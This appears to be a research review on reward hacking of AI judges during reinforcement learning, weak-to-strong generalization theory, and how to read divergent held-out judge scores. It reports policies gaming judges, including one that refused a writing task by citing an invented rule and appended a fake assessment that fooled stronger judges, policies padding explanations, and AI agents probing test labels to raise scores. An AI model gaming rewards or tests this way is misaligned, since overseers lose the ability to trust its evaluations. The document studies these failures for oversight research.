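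The same thing happened early in the runs with true answers, so this kind of rise isn't a sign of hacking either. It is a reason to compare checkpoints with greedy decoding as well as with sampled answers. (Nor was it the whole story. On problems where greedy decoding failed, the larger policy's sampled accuracy rose from 12% to 22%.)

The first answer checker Wang used as ground truth required the final number to follow a row of hash signs, as in the training examples, but some policies stopped using that format. In two runs of the smaller policy against the 7-billion-parameter judge, accuracy after 150 steps was 1% and 6% under the strict checker, but under a more lenient one it had not fallen from its starting level of about 33%. A team that relied on the strict checker would have seen acceptance rise while measured accuracy collapsed, and would have raised a false alarm.

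The lenient checker also made mistakes. If there were no hash signs, it took the last number in the text, so it extracted 2 from "240 oysters in 2 hours". Wang read 50 accepted answers that this checker had marked wrong, all from the larger policy under the 7-billion-parameter judge. Twelve were correct, so about a quarter of the apparent hacks in this pairing were good answers. The error rate across six pairings was only 5.7%.

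### Does the gap or the judge's accuracy drive hacking?

Kenton and colleagues hold that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. On this view, the risk depends on the capability gap, so a judge that is adequate today becomes unsafe as the policy improves. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, similarly models the chance of successful oversight as a function of the capability gap. The paper's estimates also depend heavily on the task. At one fixed gap, the estimated success of a chain of models overseeing each other ranged from 9.4% to 51.7% across four games.

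The rival view is that a judge's accuracy determines how badly a policy can fool it, regardless of the policy's skill. If so, a team could measure the judge's accuracy before training and roughly estimate how badly the policy could fool it.

Wang designed the 12 pairings to compare these accounts. Wang measured judge accuracy by AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The gap was the difference between the judge's AUC and the policy's starting accuracy, both in log-odds.

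One comparison clearly contradicts the gap account, under which a judge with a bigger lead over its policy should be harder to fool. The 3-billion judge had a bigger lead over the 0.5-billion policy than the 7-billion judge had over the 1.5-billion policy (2.40 against 1.49 on Wang's scale). Yet the share of wrong answers the 3-billion judge accepted rose from 27% to 86%, while the 7-billion judge's share rose from 22% to 54%. The 3-billion judge also reached the halfway mark, where it accepted half of the wrong answers it would at first have rejected, about 3.5 times sooner than the 7-billion judge.

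Across all 12 pairings, hacking tended to be less deep when the judge was more accurate (correlation with the judge's AUC −0.69, interval −0.94 to −0.14). Its depth showed no clear relationship with the gap (correlation −0.30, interval −0.80 to 0.34).

The design can't establish that judge accuracy is the better explanation, though the result seems to favor it. Wang computes the gap from the judge's AUC, so among pairings with the same policy, ranking judges by gap or by AUC gives exactly the same order. There are only two policies, both small models, so all the evidence that could separate the two explanations comes from the contrast between them. The interval for the difference between the two correlations reaches zero, and it is probably too narrow because the 12 pairings share judges and policies and so are not independent.

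The pairings also don't test the gap account's main case, in which the policy is stronger than its judge. In 11 of them, the judge was at least as large as the policy. The exception paired the 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge from a different model family. That judge was only slightly weaker, solving 58.5% of the problems compared with the policy's 61%. By the end, it accepted 99% of wrong answers, but the 1.5-billion-parameter judge used for comparison accepted 98%, which left almost no room for a smaller judge to do worse. None of the policies outgrew its judge during training, because they barely improved.

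Kenton and colleagues' evidence has the opposite weakness. They made their judge worse by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, and the policy hacked it faster. This both lowered the judge's accuracy and widened the gap between judge and policy, so the result fits both accounts. A cleaner test would keep the judge fixed and vary the policy. Wang did this with two policy sizes and got mixed results. Wang also notes that in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's early experiments, a policy with 6 billion parameters overoptimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion. This favours the judge account, though Gao, Schulman and Hilton mention conflicting internal findings.

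A judge's accuracy before training doesn't guarantee that it will resist exploitation either. Judges from three model families, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters, differed widely in how badly policies fooled them. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a policy exploited a verifier tuned to check mathematics, and the score from GPT-4o, the reference judge, fell steeply late in training. A better judge does seem to help. In Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric-based training, a judge that agreed with the reference models 92% of the time allowed less hacking than one that agreed 76% to 82% of the time, but did not eliminate it.

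Asking *which* errors the judge makes may resolve the dispute. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied policies that explain why an access-control system allowed or blocked a request. A program can compute exactly which features of the request decided the outcome, so the researchers knew the true quality of every explanation, on a scale with a maximum of 1. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy against verifiers that were faulty in different ways.

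One verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to justify the decision, so it overlooked padding. The policy learned to cite nearly everything, for instance eight features where three decided the case. The verifier's score reached 0.94 while true quality fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Another verifier had an outdated copy of the rules with one missing. True quality rose to 0.88 in one run and 0.84 in the other, about as high as with a perfect verifier. By the end of training, this verifier scored the explanations more than 0.3 below their true quality, but it still mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones, and the training algorithm depends mainly on the ranking.

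In this small, fully measured example, an evaluator gave low scores to a policy that had really improved. The experiment also suggests that a judge is dangerous when it overrates something the policy can easily produce. The danger also depends on the policy's skill. With a different base model, the verifier that overlooked padding did no clear harm at first, but it did significant damage after longer preparatory training had raised that model's starting quality from 0.67 to 0.76. The damage varied severalfold between software set-ups for reasons the researchers could not find, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

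Policies don't always hack their judges, at least not quickly. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) describes training a 1.7-billion-parameter policy using a judge's estimated probability that an answer was correct as the reward. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities on 1,024 labelled answers to match how often answers were actually correct. The policy's score on a standard mathematics test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when the reward came from the answer key. Random rewards produced almost no gain. The researchers saw no hacking in 100 training steps.

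That is a counterexample to the idea that training on a judge's reward must lead to hacking within a short run. But their company built the judge, which has 26 billion parameters, about 15 times as many as the policy. The judge was both accurate and far ahead of the policy, so we can't use this result to choose between the two accounts either. On problems that the policy mostly failed at the start, where a policy has the most left to learn, the judge's average estimate was 28%, but only 17% of the answers were correct.

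A team choosing a judge has good reason to seek a more accurate one, even if the gap between judge and policy also turns out to matter. The evidence doesn't support treating a judge as safe just because it is larger than the policy.

### When the held-out judge is fooled too

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report the creative-writing result that Gupta and Joshi mention in their survey, where policies also fooled a held-out judge, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as a "gold-standard" judge that scored answers from 0 to 9. They used its scores to train smaller judges, some of which gave a score directly while others reasoned first. They then trained policies against the smaller judges and had the gold-standard judge score the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out requests.

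With judges that scored directly, most policies eventually got the maximum score from their training judge while the gold-standard score fell, which is the usual divergence. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, both scores rose, and the gold-standard score climbed steeply after roughly 700 to 1,000 steps, so the training would have looked successful from the curves alone.

The outputs showed that a trained policy with 8 billion parameters had learned to trick the gold-standard judge. Asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, it refused, citing a platform rule against writing essays that it had invented. It then added a line marking the end of its response and wrote an assessment praising the refusal. The judge accepted the invented rule and considered the top score of 9 appropriate. The policy used this strategy consistently across the 100 outputs that the researchers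 inspected. The trick still worked after they rewrote the judge's instructions to target it. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time.

This policy fooled models much stronger than itself, so a held-out judge's approval may not mean much even when the judge is more capable than the policy.

The training judges and the gold-standard judge were also far from independent. The reasoning judges had learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues left out that step, the gold-standard score fell during training, as it had with the direct judges. They conclude that imitation is important for making a judge effective. Another plausible reading is that imitation passed on the gold-standard judge's blind spots, making an exploit against one judge more likely to work on the other. That can't be the full explanation,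 because nobody had trained the reasoning judges to imitate GPT-4.1.

A judge's agreement with the gold-standard judge on a fixed set of answers did not predict how well policies trained against it would score. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored answers directly agreed with the gold-standard judge slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), but policies trained against the 14-billion-parameter judge still ended with low gold-standard scores.

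Exploits can carry over to unrelated judges, but the extent varies. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a policy trained on its own judgments raised its pass rate from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at 20%. A strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the resulting errors. Wang found less transfer: errors that had fooled the weakest Qwen2.5 judge hardly transferred to a Llama judge, while those that had fooled the larger Qwen2.5 judges transferred partially. Exploits learned against a weak judge may therefore be easier for an outside judge to catch than exploits learned against a strong one.

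Human judges can be misled too. Kenton and colleagues summarize *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2025) as showing that training on human feedback can encourage convincing but factually flawed outputs. Replacing an AI judge with quick human ratings would not necessarily expose the problem.

### How far small models and mathematics limit the results

Wang's policies had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges had at most 8 billion and answered without reasoning first. Wang's study found no improvement phase, but this probably doesn't generalise, because Kenton and colleagues' runs suggest that larger policies have more unused ability for a judge's reward to bring out. There is better evidence that policies can exploit judges larger than themselves, since Liu and colleagues found the same with different models and tasks.

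Kenton and colleagues used far more capable models, but their evidence comes from three runs on one private dataset, and they compared results with true answers in only a single run. The policy and the judge also have similar designs and training data. A human expert or a model from another developer might make different mistakes as a judge.

Mathematics makes these experiments possible because final answers are easy to check. It also makes them unrepresentative. A judge can solve an arithmetic problem itself and compare answers, but it can't do that for an essay or a research plan, where persuasion may count for more. A final answer can also be right when the reasoning behind it is flawed, so accuracy in these studies doesn't measure the quality of the whole solution.

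The studies are also biased towards finding hacking. In nearly all the runs, the judge supplied the reward, so the policy had no incentive to produce correct work that the judge would reject. Wang's control runs with true answers could have revealed gains the judge missed, because the software still logged the judge's scores, but the paper doesn't report acceptance rates for those runs.

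## When is disagreement with a weaker judge a sign of a better policy?

In research on weak-to-strong supervision, a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels and often becomes more accurate than the weaker model by departing from some of those labels. These results depend on training the stronger model to agree with the weaker one. Nobody trains a policy to agree with its held-out judges, so the results may not mean that a low held-out score can be a sign of a better policy.

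### Students that outperform their supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran the first large experiment of this kind at OpenAI. They wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used small models as stand-ins for the people. They trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels. The supervisor then labelled new examples, and a larger model, the student, was trained on those labels, including the wrong ones. They also trained the larger model on correct labels to find roughly the best it can do on the task, which they call the ceiling.

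Their main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the PGR is 50%. A student that merely imitates its supervisor has a PGR of zero.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computation in its initial training as the smallest. Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every setting, but the gain varied by task. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when the two models were closer in size. Of the three tasks, the most like judging open-ended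 work was predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is what a reward model does. On that task, students usually recovered only about 10%.

Burns and colleagues suggest that the larger model already has most of the relevant ability and the labels only need to show it which task to perform. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes the gains to complementary knowledge. A student with 60% accuracy can learn from a teacher with 70% and reach 75% if each knows things the other doesn't.

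### What the students' disagreements showed

Burns and colleagues also measured how often students gave the same answer as their supervisors. With ordinary training, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they had copied some of the supervisors' mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes, even though training pushed them to match every label.

The researchers then changed the training to also reinforce the student's confidence in its own predictions, including those that contradicted the labels. On the language questions, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest supervisor and the largest student. Agreement with the supervisor fell, mostly on questions the supervisor had got wrong.

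If the supervisor were also the held-out judge, it could miss a real gain in the student's accuracy. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of a set of yes/no questions. A student gives the same answer on 95% of the questions the supervisor gets right and on 60% of those it gets wrong. The student's accuracy is 66.5% + 12% = 78.5%, and it agrees with the supervisor on 84.5% of the questions. A perfect student would agree on only 70%, so improving from 78.5% to perfect accuracy would lower the student's score from this judge by 14.5 points.

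On a yes/no question, exactly one of two disagreeing models is right. If they disagree on a share $D$ of the questions, and the student is right on a share $q$ of those, then

$$\text{student accuracy} - \text{supervisor accuracy} = qD - (1-q)D = (2q-1)D.$$

In the example, $D$ is 15.5% and $q$ is about 77%, which gives the gain of 8.5 points. More disagreement means a larger gain if $q$ is above one half, and a larger loss if it is below. A team can measure $D$ by comparing the two sets of answers, but to measure $q$ it has to find out which answer is right where they differ.

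When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell within one pass through the training data, because the student had started to fit the supervisor's errors. Stopping each run at its best point, which requires correct labels to find, would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on this task and 15 on the language questions.

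### Later experiments

Those students learned by copying labels. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, also tried reinforcement learning, which is closer to the runs that concern us here. Their teacher had 1.7 billion parameters and solved only 4.3% of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Two larger students trained on its answers to a different set of competition problems, and then took the same examination:

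| Student | Before training | Teacher's answers, unfiltered | Teacher's answers, filtered | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 10.9% | 19.6% | 22.0% | 22.9% |
| 8 billion parameters | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |

The researchers trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether an answer was right, and kept the answers it rated highest. Only about 69% of those were correct, yet the students trained on them did almost as well as students trained on correct answers.

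Both students were better than the teacher before training, so their improvement over their own starting points matters more than their lead over the teacher. PGR doesn't separate the two. By that measure, the smaller student would have recovered about 36% of the gap without any training.

Gains over a teacher can also be limited to one kind of data. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on preference labels from much smaller models, then tested them on other preference datasets of the same broad type. One student beat its teacher by 1.48 points on the dataset it had trained on, but by only 0.52 on another. Keeping the student's internal representations close to their original state helped in most cases. However, one student trained this way beat its teacher by 0.33 points on its training dataset and 4.69 points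 on a second dataset, but scored 2.61 points below it on a third. The same departure from the teacher can therefore improve judgments on some questions and worsen them on others.

Some recent gains are much larger. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an Anthropic project in which two people spent seven days tuning four published methods on chat preferences and reached a PGR of 23%. A team of AI agents reached 97% within five days. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on a larger model with Anthropic's production training, it improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they failed to draw out the larger model's preferences properly, so the small gain may not reflect a basic limit of the method.

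### Why a student that cannot copy every error improves

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that disagreement guarantees an improvement under certain conditions. They treat each model as a function that gives a number for every input, and measure the distance between two models by the average squared difference between their outputs. Let $T$ be the truth, $W$ the weak teacher, $S$ the student, and $V$ the set of all functions that the student could become through training. The theorem has three conditions:

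- $V$ is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in $V$ is also in $V$. This holds if training adjusts only the last, linear layer of the student's network.
- $V$ contains the truth, so the student could in principle be perfect.
- $S$ is the member of $V$ closest to $W$. In geometry, this is the projection of $W$ onto $V$. It is what a student would reach by fitting unlimited labels from the teacher as well as it can.

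The theorem then states that the student's error is at most the teacher's error minus their disagreement:

$$\|S-T\|^2 \le \|W-T\|^2 - \|W-S\|^2$$

To prove it, imagine moving the student a fraction $t$ of the way towards the truth, to $S + t(T-S)$. This point is still in $V$, because $V$ is convex and contains both $S$ and $T$. Since $S$ is already as close to the teacher as any point in $V$, the move cannot bring it closer:

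$$\|W - S - t(T-S)\|^2 \ge \|W-S\|^2$$

Expanding the left side and cancelling $\|W-S\|^2$ gives

$$t^2\|T-S\|^2 - 2t\langle W-S,\ T-S\rangle \ge 0.$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, here the average product of the two differences. It is positive when they point in broadly the same direction. Dividing by $t$ and letting $t$ shrink to zero leaves $\langle W-S,\ T-S\rangle \le 0$. Seen from the student, then, the directions to the teacher and to the truth are at least a right angle apart. The teacher's error expands to

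$$\|W-T\|^2 = \|W-S\|^2 + \|S-T\|^2 - 2\langle W-S,\ T-S\rangle.$$

The last term cannot lower the total, so the teacher's error is at least the disagreement plus the student's error. Subtracting the disagreement from both sides gives the theorem. This is Pythagoras' theorem with the equality replaced by an inequality for angles wider than 90 degrees.

For example, suppose a point in the plane represents a model's outputs on two inputs, and we add the squared differences instead of averaging them. The truth is at (0, 0), the teacher is at (3, 4), and the student can reach any point on the horizontal axis. The teacher's squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. The closest the student can get to the teacher is (3, 0). There, its disagreement with the teacher is 16, and its squared error is 25 − 16 = 9.

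The student keeps the teacher's error of 3 along the axis because it can copy that error, but it doesn't keep the error of 4, which it can't copy. If the student could reach (3, 4), it would copy the teacher exactly, so it would neither disagree with the teacher nor improve on it. This is consistent with Burns and colleagues' early tests of different kinds of supervisor error, in which students improved more when the errors were harder to imitate.

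### A policy that never tried to agree

Now put policies on the same horizontal axis, but train them on a separate reward and use the model at (3, 4) only as a held-out judge. They can end up anywhere on the axis:

| Model | Position | Disagreement with the judge | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student trained on the judge's labels | (3, 0) | 16 | 9 |
| Perfect policy | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 |
| Poor policy | (6, 0) | 25 | 36 |
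| Very poor policy | (10, 0) | 65 | 100 |

The policy at (10, 0) disagrees with the judge by 49 + 16 = 65 and has four times the judge's error. The theorem would give it an error of at most 25 − 65 = −40, which is impossible. The middle rows are more troubling in practice because two policies disagree with the judge by the same amount, yet one is perfect and the other is worse than the judge.

The projection condition is the one that fails here. In the theorem, the student moves as close to the teacher as it can, so any remaining disagreement consists of the teacher's errors that the student couldn't copy. A policy trained on a separate reward wasn't trained to match the held-out judge, so its disagreement may come from better answers, worse answers or exploitation of the training judge.

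The other conditions are doubtful too. Reinforcement learning usually adjusts the whole network, so the set of functions it can reach is generally not convex, and correct behaviour may lie outside that set. The theorem also compares two models' answers to a fixed set of inputs, whereas a held-out judge scores whatever the policy writes, and its error rates can change as the policy's writing changes.

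Disagreement beyond the judge's error rate must come from the policy's mistakes. Suppose a policy and a judge answer the same questions and disagree on 30% of them, and the judge is wrong on no more than 10%. Then the judge is right and the policy is wrong on at least 20% of the questions. To use this, a team has to know the judge's error rate on these particular questions.

### What later theorems still assume

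Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, a loss that grows as a model gives less probability to the correct label, so a theorem about squared error doesn't directly cover them. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to cross-entropy and related losses. The student must still be able to represent the true function. The measure of discrepancy between student and teacher also depends on which model comes first, and the proof requires the student to minimize it in the opposite order from standard training. To avoid assuming convexity, they let the student be a weighted average of $k$ classifiers, which adds an error term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{k}$.

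The researchers tested this with GPT-2 as the teacher and three larger versions as students. Larger students disagreed more with the teacher and had lower loss, as the theorem suggests. But the improvement was consistently smaller than the disagreement, while the theorem guarantees that it is at least as large, up to a small error term. The main reason seems to be that the students couldn't closely match the correct labels, since even students trained on those labels had considerable loss. When the researchers measured error against the best student they could train, rather than against the correct labels, the improvement and the disagreement matched much better.

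Even when a student has been trained to agree with the weaker judge, their disagreement can overstate the student's gain. The theorem is also about loss, and a model can lower its loss without getting more answers right.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, dropped the assumptions of convexity and of a reachable truth. Their inequality holds on average over random variation in training, and has a remainder $\epsilon$:

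$$\text{student error} \le \text{teacher error} - \text{disagreement} + \epsilon$$

For squared error, $\epsilon$ is twice the square root of the student's error, multiplied by the student's distance from an "average teacher", which is the average of all the teachers that could have led to this student, weighted by how likely each one is. If the student matches the average teacher, $\epsilon$ is zero, and the gain equals how much individual teachers scatter around their average. The student has then averaged out one teacher's accidental mistakes, but it keeps any mistake that all these teachers share. Xu and colleagues show that, in a simple mathematical model, a large enough student approaches the average teacher.

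The policy at (10, 0) shows how loose the bound can become when the assumptions are dropped. With a single fixed teacher, the average teacher is that teacher, so $\epsilon = 2 \times 10 \times \sqrt{65} \approx 161$. The inequality then allows an error of up to 25 − 65 + 161 = 121. The true error of 100 is within this bound, but the bound is almost five times the teacher's error, so it gives no reason to expect an improvement.

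Theories differ on what stops a student from copying its teacher completely. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the usual assumptions: the student has more capacity than the teacher, training penalises complicated solutions more heavily, or training stops early. It then studies students for which none of these assumptions hold, but which see too few labelled examples to reproduce the teacher exactly. In all of these theories the student learns from the teacher it disagrees with, so they give no guarantee about a judge the policy never learned from. Xu and colleagues add that existing theory has no quantitative account of how a model's initial training shapes the result, though much of the gain in practice seems to come from that training.

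### Where the training reward gets its information

Several sources can give the training reward information that the held-out judges lack. A reference answer can show whether a final answer is right even if no judge can follow the derivation. Hidden tests check a program by running it instead of reading it. A proof checker verifies every step of a formal proof, however unfamiliar the approach, though people still have to check that the formal statement is the one they meant. A stronger model may follow arguments that the held-out judges can't. Real outcomes, such as whether a forecast came true, can show that a policy was right when every judge thought it was wrong.

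When the reward comes from a source better informed than the held-out judges, their rejection may well be a mistake. But if the reward comes from an AI judge with the same information, all the judges assess the same text with similar ability. Training has selected outputs for high scores from only the training judge, so its approval is less trustworthy than it was before training, while the held-out judges' rejection has lost less of its value as evidence. In that case, there is little reason to think the held-out judges missed a genuine gain.

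A strong enough source can expose errors in an answer key. In Uzunoğlu and colleagues' chess experiments, each puzzle had one official best move, but their filter sometimes rated a different move by the teacher as highly trustworthy. When they compared these moves using Stockfish, a chess engine that plays far better than any person, the teacher's move was often stronger than the official one. Replacing the supposedly wrong moves, 4.7% of those in the training data, with the official ones made students of all four sizes slightly worse, with the largest scoring 43.6% instead of 44.1%. A held-out checker that relied on the key would therefore have penalised some of the better moves.

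Even with an accurate reward, a policy may not improve in the way its developers intended. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained models with reinforcement learning on as few as eight mathematics problems, using correct reference answers. A Llama model reached the maximum reward much faster than Qwen models but improved less on new problems. An AI judge found that the reasoning behind many of the Llama model's correct answers didn't support them, which suggests that the model had memorised the answers. A held-out judge that reads the reasoning has good reason to reject such a solution, even though the answer is correct.

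Models can also find correct answers in ways that nobody intended. The AI agents in Wen and colleagues' project had to find ways to train a strong model from a weak model's labels, without seeing the correct ones. On coding problems, they wrote tests and ran the solutions to see which worked. Elsewhere, they took the five test examples they were least sure about, submitted both possible answers for each, and checked which one raised the score. These labels were correct, but the resulting scores did not measure how well a weak model can train a strong one.

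### Gains without a better-informed source

Weak-to-strong experiments seem to contradict the argument about sources, because students improve with labels from a model that knows less than they do. The policy that Kenton and colleagues trained also improved this way, overtaking its judge before exploiting it. In *SwS* (2025), a policy improved at mathematics by training on problems whose reference answers came from a generally weaker teacher. Before training, the researchers removed problems on which the policy almost never matched the reference answer. This removed many of the wrong labels, because a policy rarely makes the same mistake as the teacher. It also removed hard problems that the teacher had solved and the policy had not, where the policy had the most to learn.

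Rahman and colleagues tested how much information the reward must contain. They trained models on up to 2,048 problems and replaced some of the correct reference answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of the reference answers wrong, most models did about as well as with all of them correct. Qwen models kept most of their gains in mathematics and science even with 70% wrong. Llama models began to do worse at 50%, and so did Qwen models on graph problems, which are rare in their initial training data. Even when 70% of the reference answers are wrong, the other 30% still provide some outside information.

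The researchers then removed the key. In one version, the policy answered each problem several times and earned reward for matching its own most common answer. In another, the reward measured how certain the policy was. Neither reward gives the policy information it doesn't already have. Rewarding certainty eventually made performance collapse in every setting. Rewarding the most common answer helped only the Qwen models with extra mathematical training. A general Qwen model improved at science at first but collapsed after 500 steps as it began giving the same output every time, which guarantees that its answers match.

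A policy can therefore improve without a better-informed source, though some of these gains may be smaller than they look. Rahman and colleagues averaged accuracy over 16 sampled answers per problem, and rewarding the most common answer directly encourages consistency. Wang's experiments showed that a policy can raise its sampled accuracy by becoming more consistent, without learning to solve many new problems.

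Whether a policy improves also depends heavily on its earlier training. Rahman and colleagues trained a small Llama model further on 52 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mathematical text, and then on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. The model then improved in three separate settings, which were training on only eight problems, training with an answer key that was 70% wrong, and training with its own most common answer as the reward. An otherwise similar Llama model with general instruction training did not improve in any of these settings. Both models received the same reward in each setting, so the difference must have come from their earlier training.

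A team that sees a divergence without a better-informed reward should therefore ask whether the policy had unused ability that training could bring out. Such ability would explain why the policy improved, but not why the held-out judges scored it lower. Students in weak-to-strong experiments usually agree with their supervisors on most questions, so a judge about as able as the supervisor would normally give the student some credit for improving. A real gain would normally lower the held-out score only if the judges also began to reject more of the policy's correct work. Reward hacking needs only a flaw in the training judge that the policy can exploit, so it is the likelier explanation until the team has checked some of the disputed outputs.

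## How strong is a low held-out score as evidence of reward hacking?

A held-out score that stops rising is weak evidence of reward hacking, because the score could also stop rising if the judge can't recognise the policy's new correct answers. A falling score is stronger evidence because it is harder to explain as a missed gain, but how strong depends on the judge's error rates and on which problems the policy now answers differently.

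### Flat scores and falling scores

Take one problem that the policy attempts many times, and let $a$ be the share of attempts that are correct. If the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) on this problem stay fixed, the acceptance formula from the first section gives a simple rule for changes in the share $S$ that the judge accepts:

$$\Delta S = (\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,\Delta a$$

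Statisticians call the difference TPR − FPR Youden's index and write it $J$. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that does worse than chance. When $J$ is near zero, acceptance hardly changes even if the policy goes from never solving the problem to always solving it. The gain lowers acceptance only if $J$ is negative.

Because $J$ varies between problems, a real test set mixes these cases. Suppose it has 60 easy problems and 40 hard ones. During training, the policy goes from solving 50 of the easy problems to solving 55, and from none of the hard ones to 30. Two held-out judges grade the answers. Both have a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 30% on easy problems. On hard problems, judge A has a TPR of 51% and an FPR of 45%, slightly better than chance, while judge B has 40% and 60%, which is worse than chance. On average,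 they accept these numbers of answers:

| | Correct answers | Judge A accepts | Judge B accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 50 → 55 | 50.5 → 53.75 | 50.5 → 53.75 |
| Hard problems | 0 → 30 | 18 → 19.8 | 24 → 18 |
| All 100 problems | 50 → 85 | 68.5 → 73.55 | 74.5 → 71.75 |

The policy's accuracy rises by 35 points, but judge A's score rises by only 5, to about 73.6%. The 30 newly solved hard problems account for less than 2 of those 5 points. If judge A could tell right answers from wrong ones as well on hard problems as on easy ones, its score would have risen by almost 23 points. Judge B's score falls to about 71.8% despite the policy's large improvement.

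Neither change would be distinguishable from noise on 100 problems, where chance alone moves each score by 4 or 5 points. A team would need about 2,100 problems at each checkpoint for judge B's fall to be two standard errors from zero, or somewhat fewer if it used the same problems at both. In practice, both judges' curves would probably look flat.

So the size of a fall in the held-out score matters. Even if the policy went on to solve all 40 hard problems, judge B would accept only 8 fewer answers among them, 16 instead of 24. In the first section's invented run, the held-out score fell by 15 points. With fixed error rates and this mix of problems, a missed gain could cause that fall only if $J$ were about −0.38 on the hard problems and the policy went from solving none of them to solving all of them.

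Judges that bad seem uncommon. *Variation in Verification* did find judging below chance on hard natural-language reasoning, but on hard mathematics problems the better judges had a $J$ of about 0.3.

A better policy can also get a lower score when the judge is no worse than chance. Suppose the policy gains the same 30 hard problems but solves only 45 of the easy ones, down from 50. Accuracy still rises from 50% to 75%, but judge A's score falls from 68.5% to about 67.1%, because the score reflects most of the five losses and very little of the thirty gains. This seems a more likely source of false alarms than judge B, since it requires only a judge that is unreliable on hard problems and a policy that now fails a few easy ones. Plotting the held-out score separately for easy and hard problems is an easy way to check for it.

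### Can a fixed judge produce a divergence?

Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias can't explain the divergence they report. Their argument holds if "bias" means a constant added to the true score, but real judges may err in other ways.

A judge with constant error rates doesn't have a constant bias, since it can overstate low accuracy and understate high accuracy. The scores of two judges with fixed but different error rates will therefore diverge as the policy improves. If the training reward in the example above comes from an accurate answer key, it rises by 35 points while judge A's score rises by 5, which would look flat on a small test set. *Rubric Dropout* makes an argument that holds when the held-out score falls, but not when it only stays flat.

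The error rates may also change as the policy's answers change. With subscript 0 for the earlier checkpoint and 1 for the later one, the full change in acceptance is

$$\Delta S = J_0\,\Delta a + a_1\,\Delta\mathrm{TPR} + (1-a_1)\,\Delta\mathrm{FPR}.$$

If the policy in the first section's run really improves, its accuracy rises from 60% to 80% while the judge's TPR drops from 90% to 52.5%. The improvement adds 0.75 × 20 = 15 points to the held-out score and the lower TPR removes 0.375 × 80 = 30, so the score falls by the observed 15 points. The loss from a lower TPR grows with the number of correct answers, so a judge that can't follow the policy's new methods lowers a good policy's score more than a poor one's.

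A judge's TPR over a whole test set can drop in this way even if its TPR on each problem stays the same. At the start of the example with judge A, all the correct answers are to easy problems, so its overall TPR is 95%. By the end, 30 of the 85 correct answers are to hard problems, and its overall TPR is 79%. A team that measured the judge's error rates only on an early checkpoint would underestimate how often it rejects correct answers from later ones.

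A fall in the held-out judge's false positive rate (FPR) can also lower the score. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are wrong at both checkpoints, and the held-out judge accepts 30% of them at first but only 5% later. Its score drops by 10 points with no change in accuracy. This could happen if the policy replaces subtle errors with crude ones that fool only the training judge. The policy is then hacking, but the drop in the held-out score exaggerates the loss of accuracy.

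In the runs by Kenton and colleagues, the frozen judge's error rates changed, but the judge became too lenient, which raises scores. A missed gain can lower a score only if the judge becomes harsher towards correct work. There is less evidence of this. Judges are harsher on harder problems, but not towards stronger solvers on the same problems.

Of the two runs that Yang and colleagues describe, the one on science questions gives much stronger evidence of reward hacking than the medical one. In the medical run, the stronger judge's average score late in training was only 3 points below its peak, and part of that drop may be luck because the peak is the best of about 30 noisy measurements. In the science run, the score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. For that drop to reflect a missed gain, the stronger judge would have to deny improved answers credit for more than a fifth of the rubric. Every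 answer late in that run also hit the length limit, which is much more consistent with padding than with real improvement.

### Quality scores and pairwise preferences

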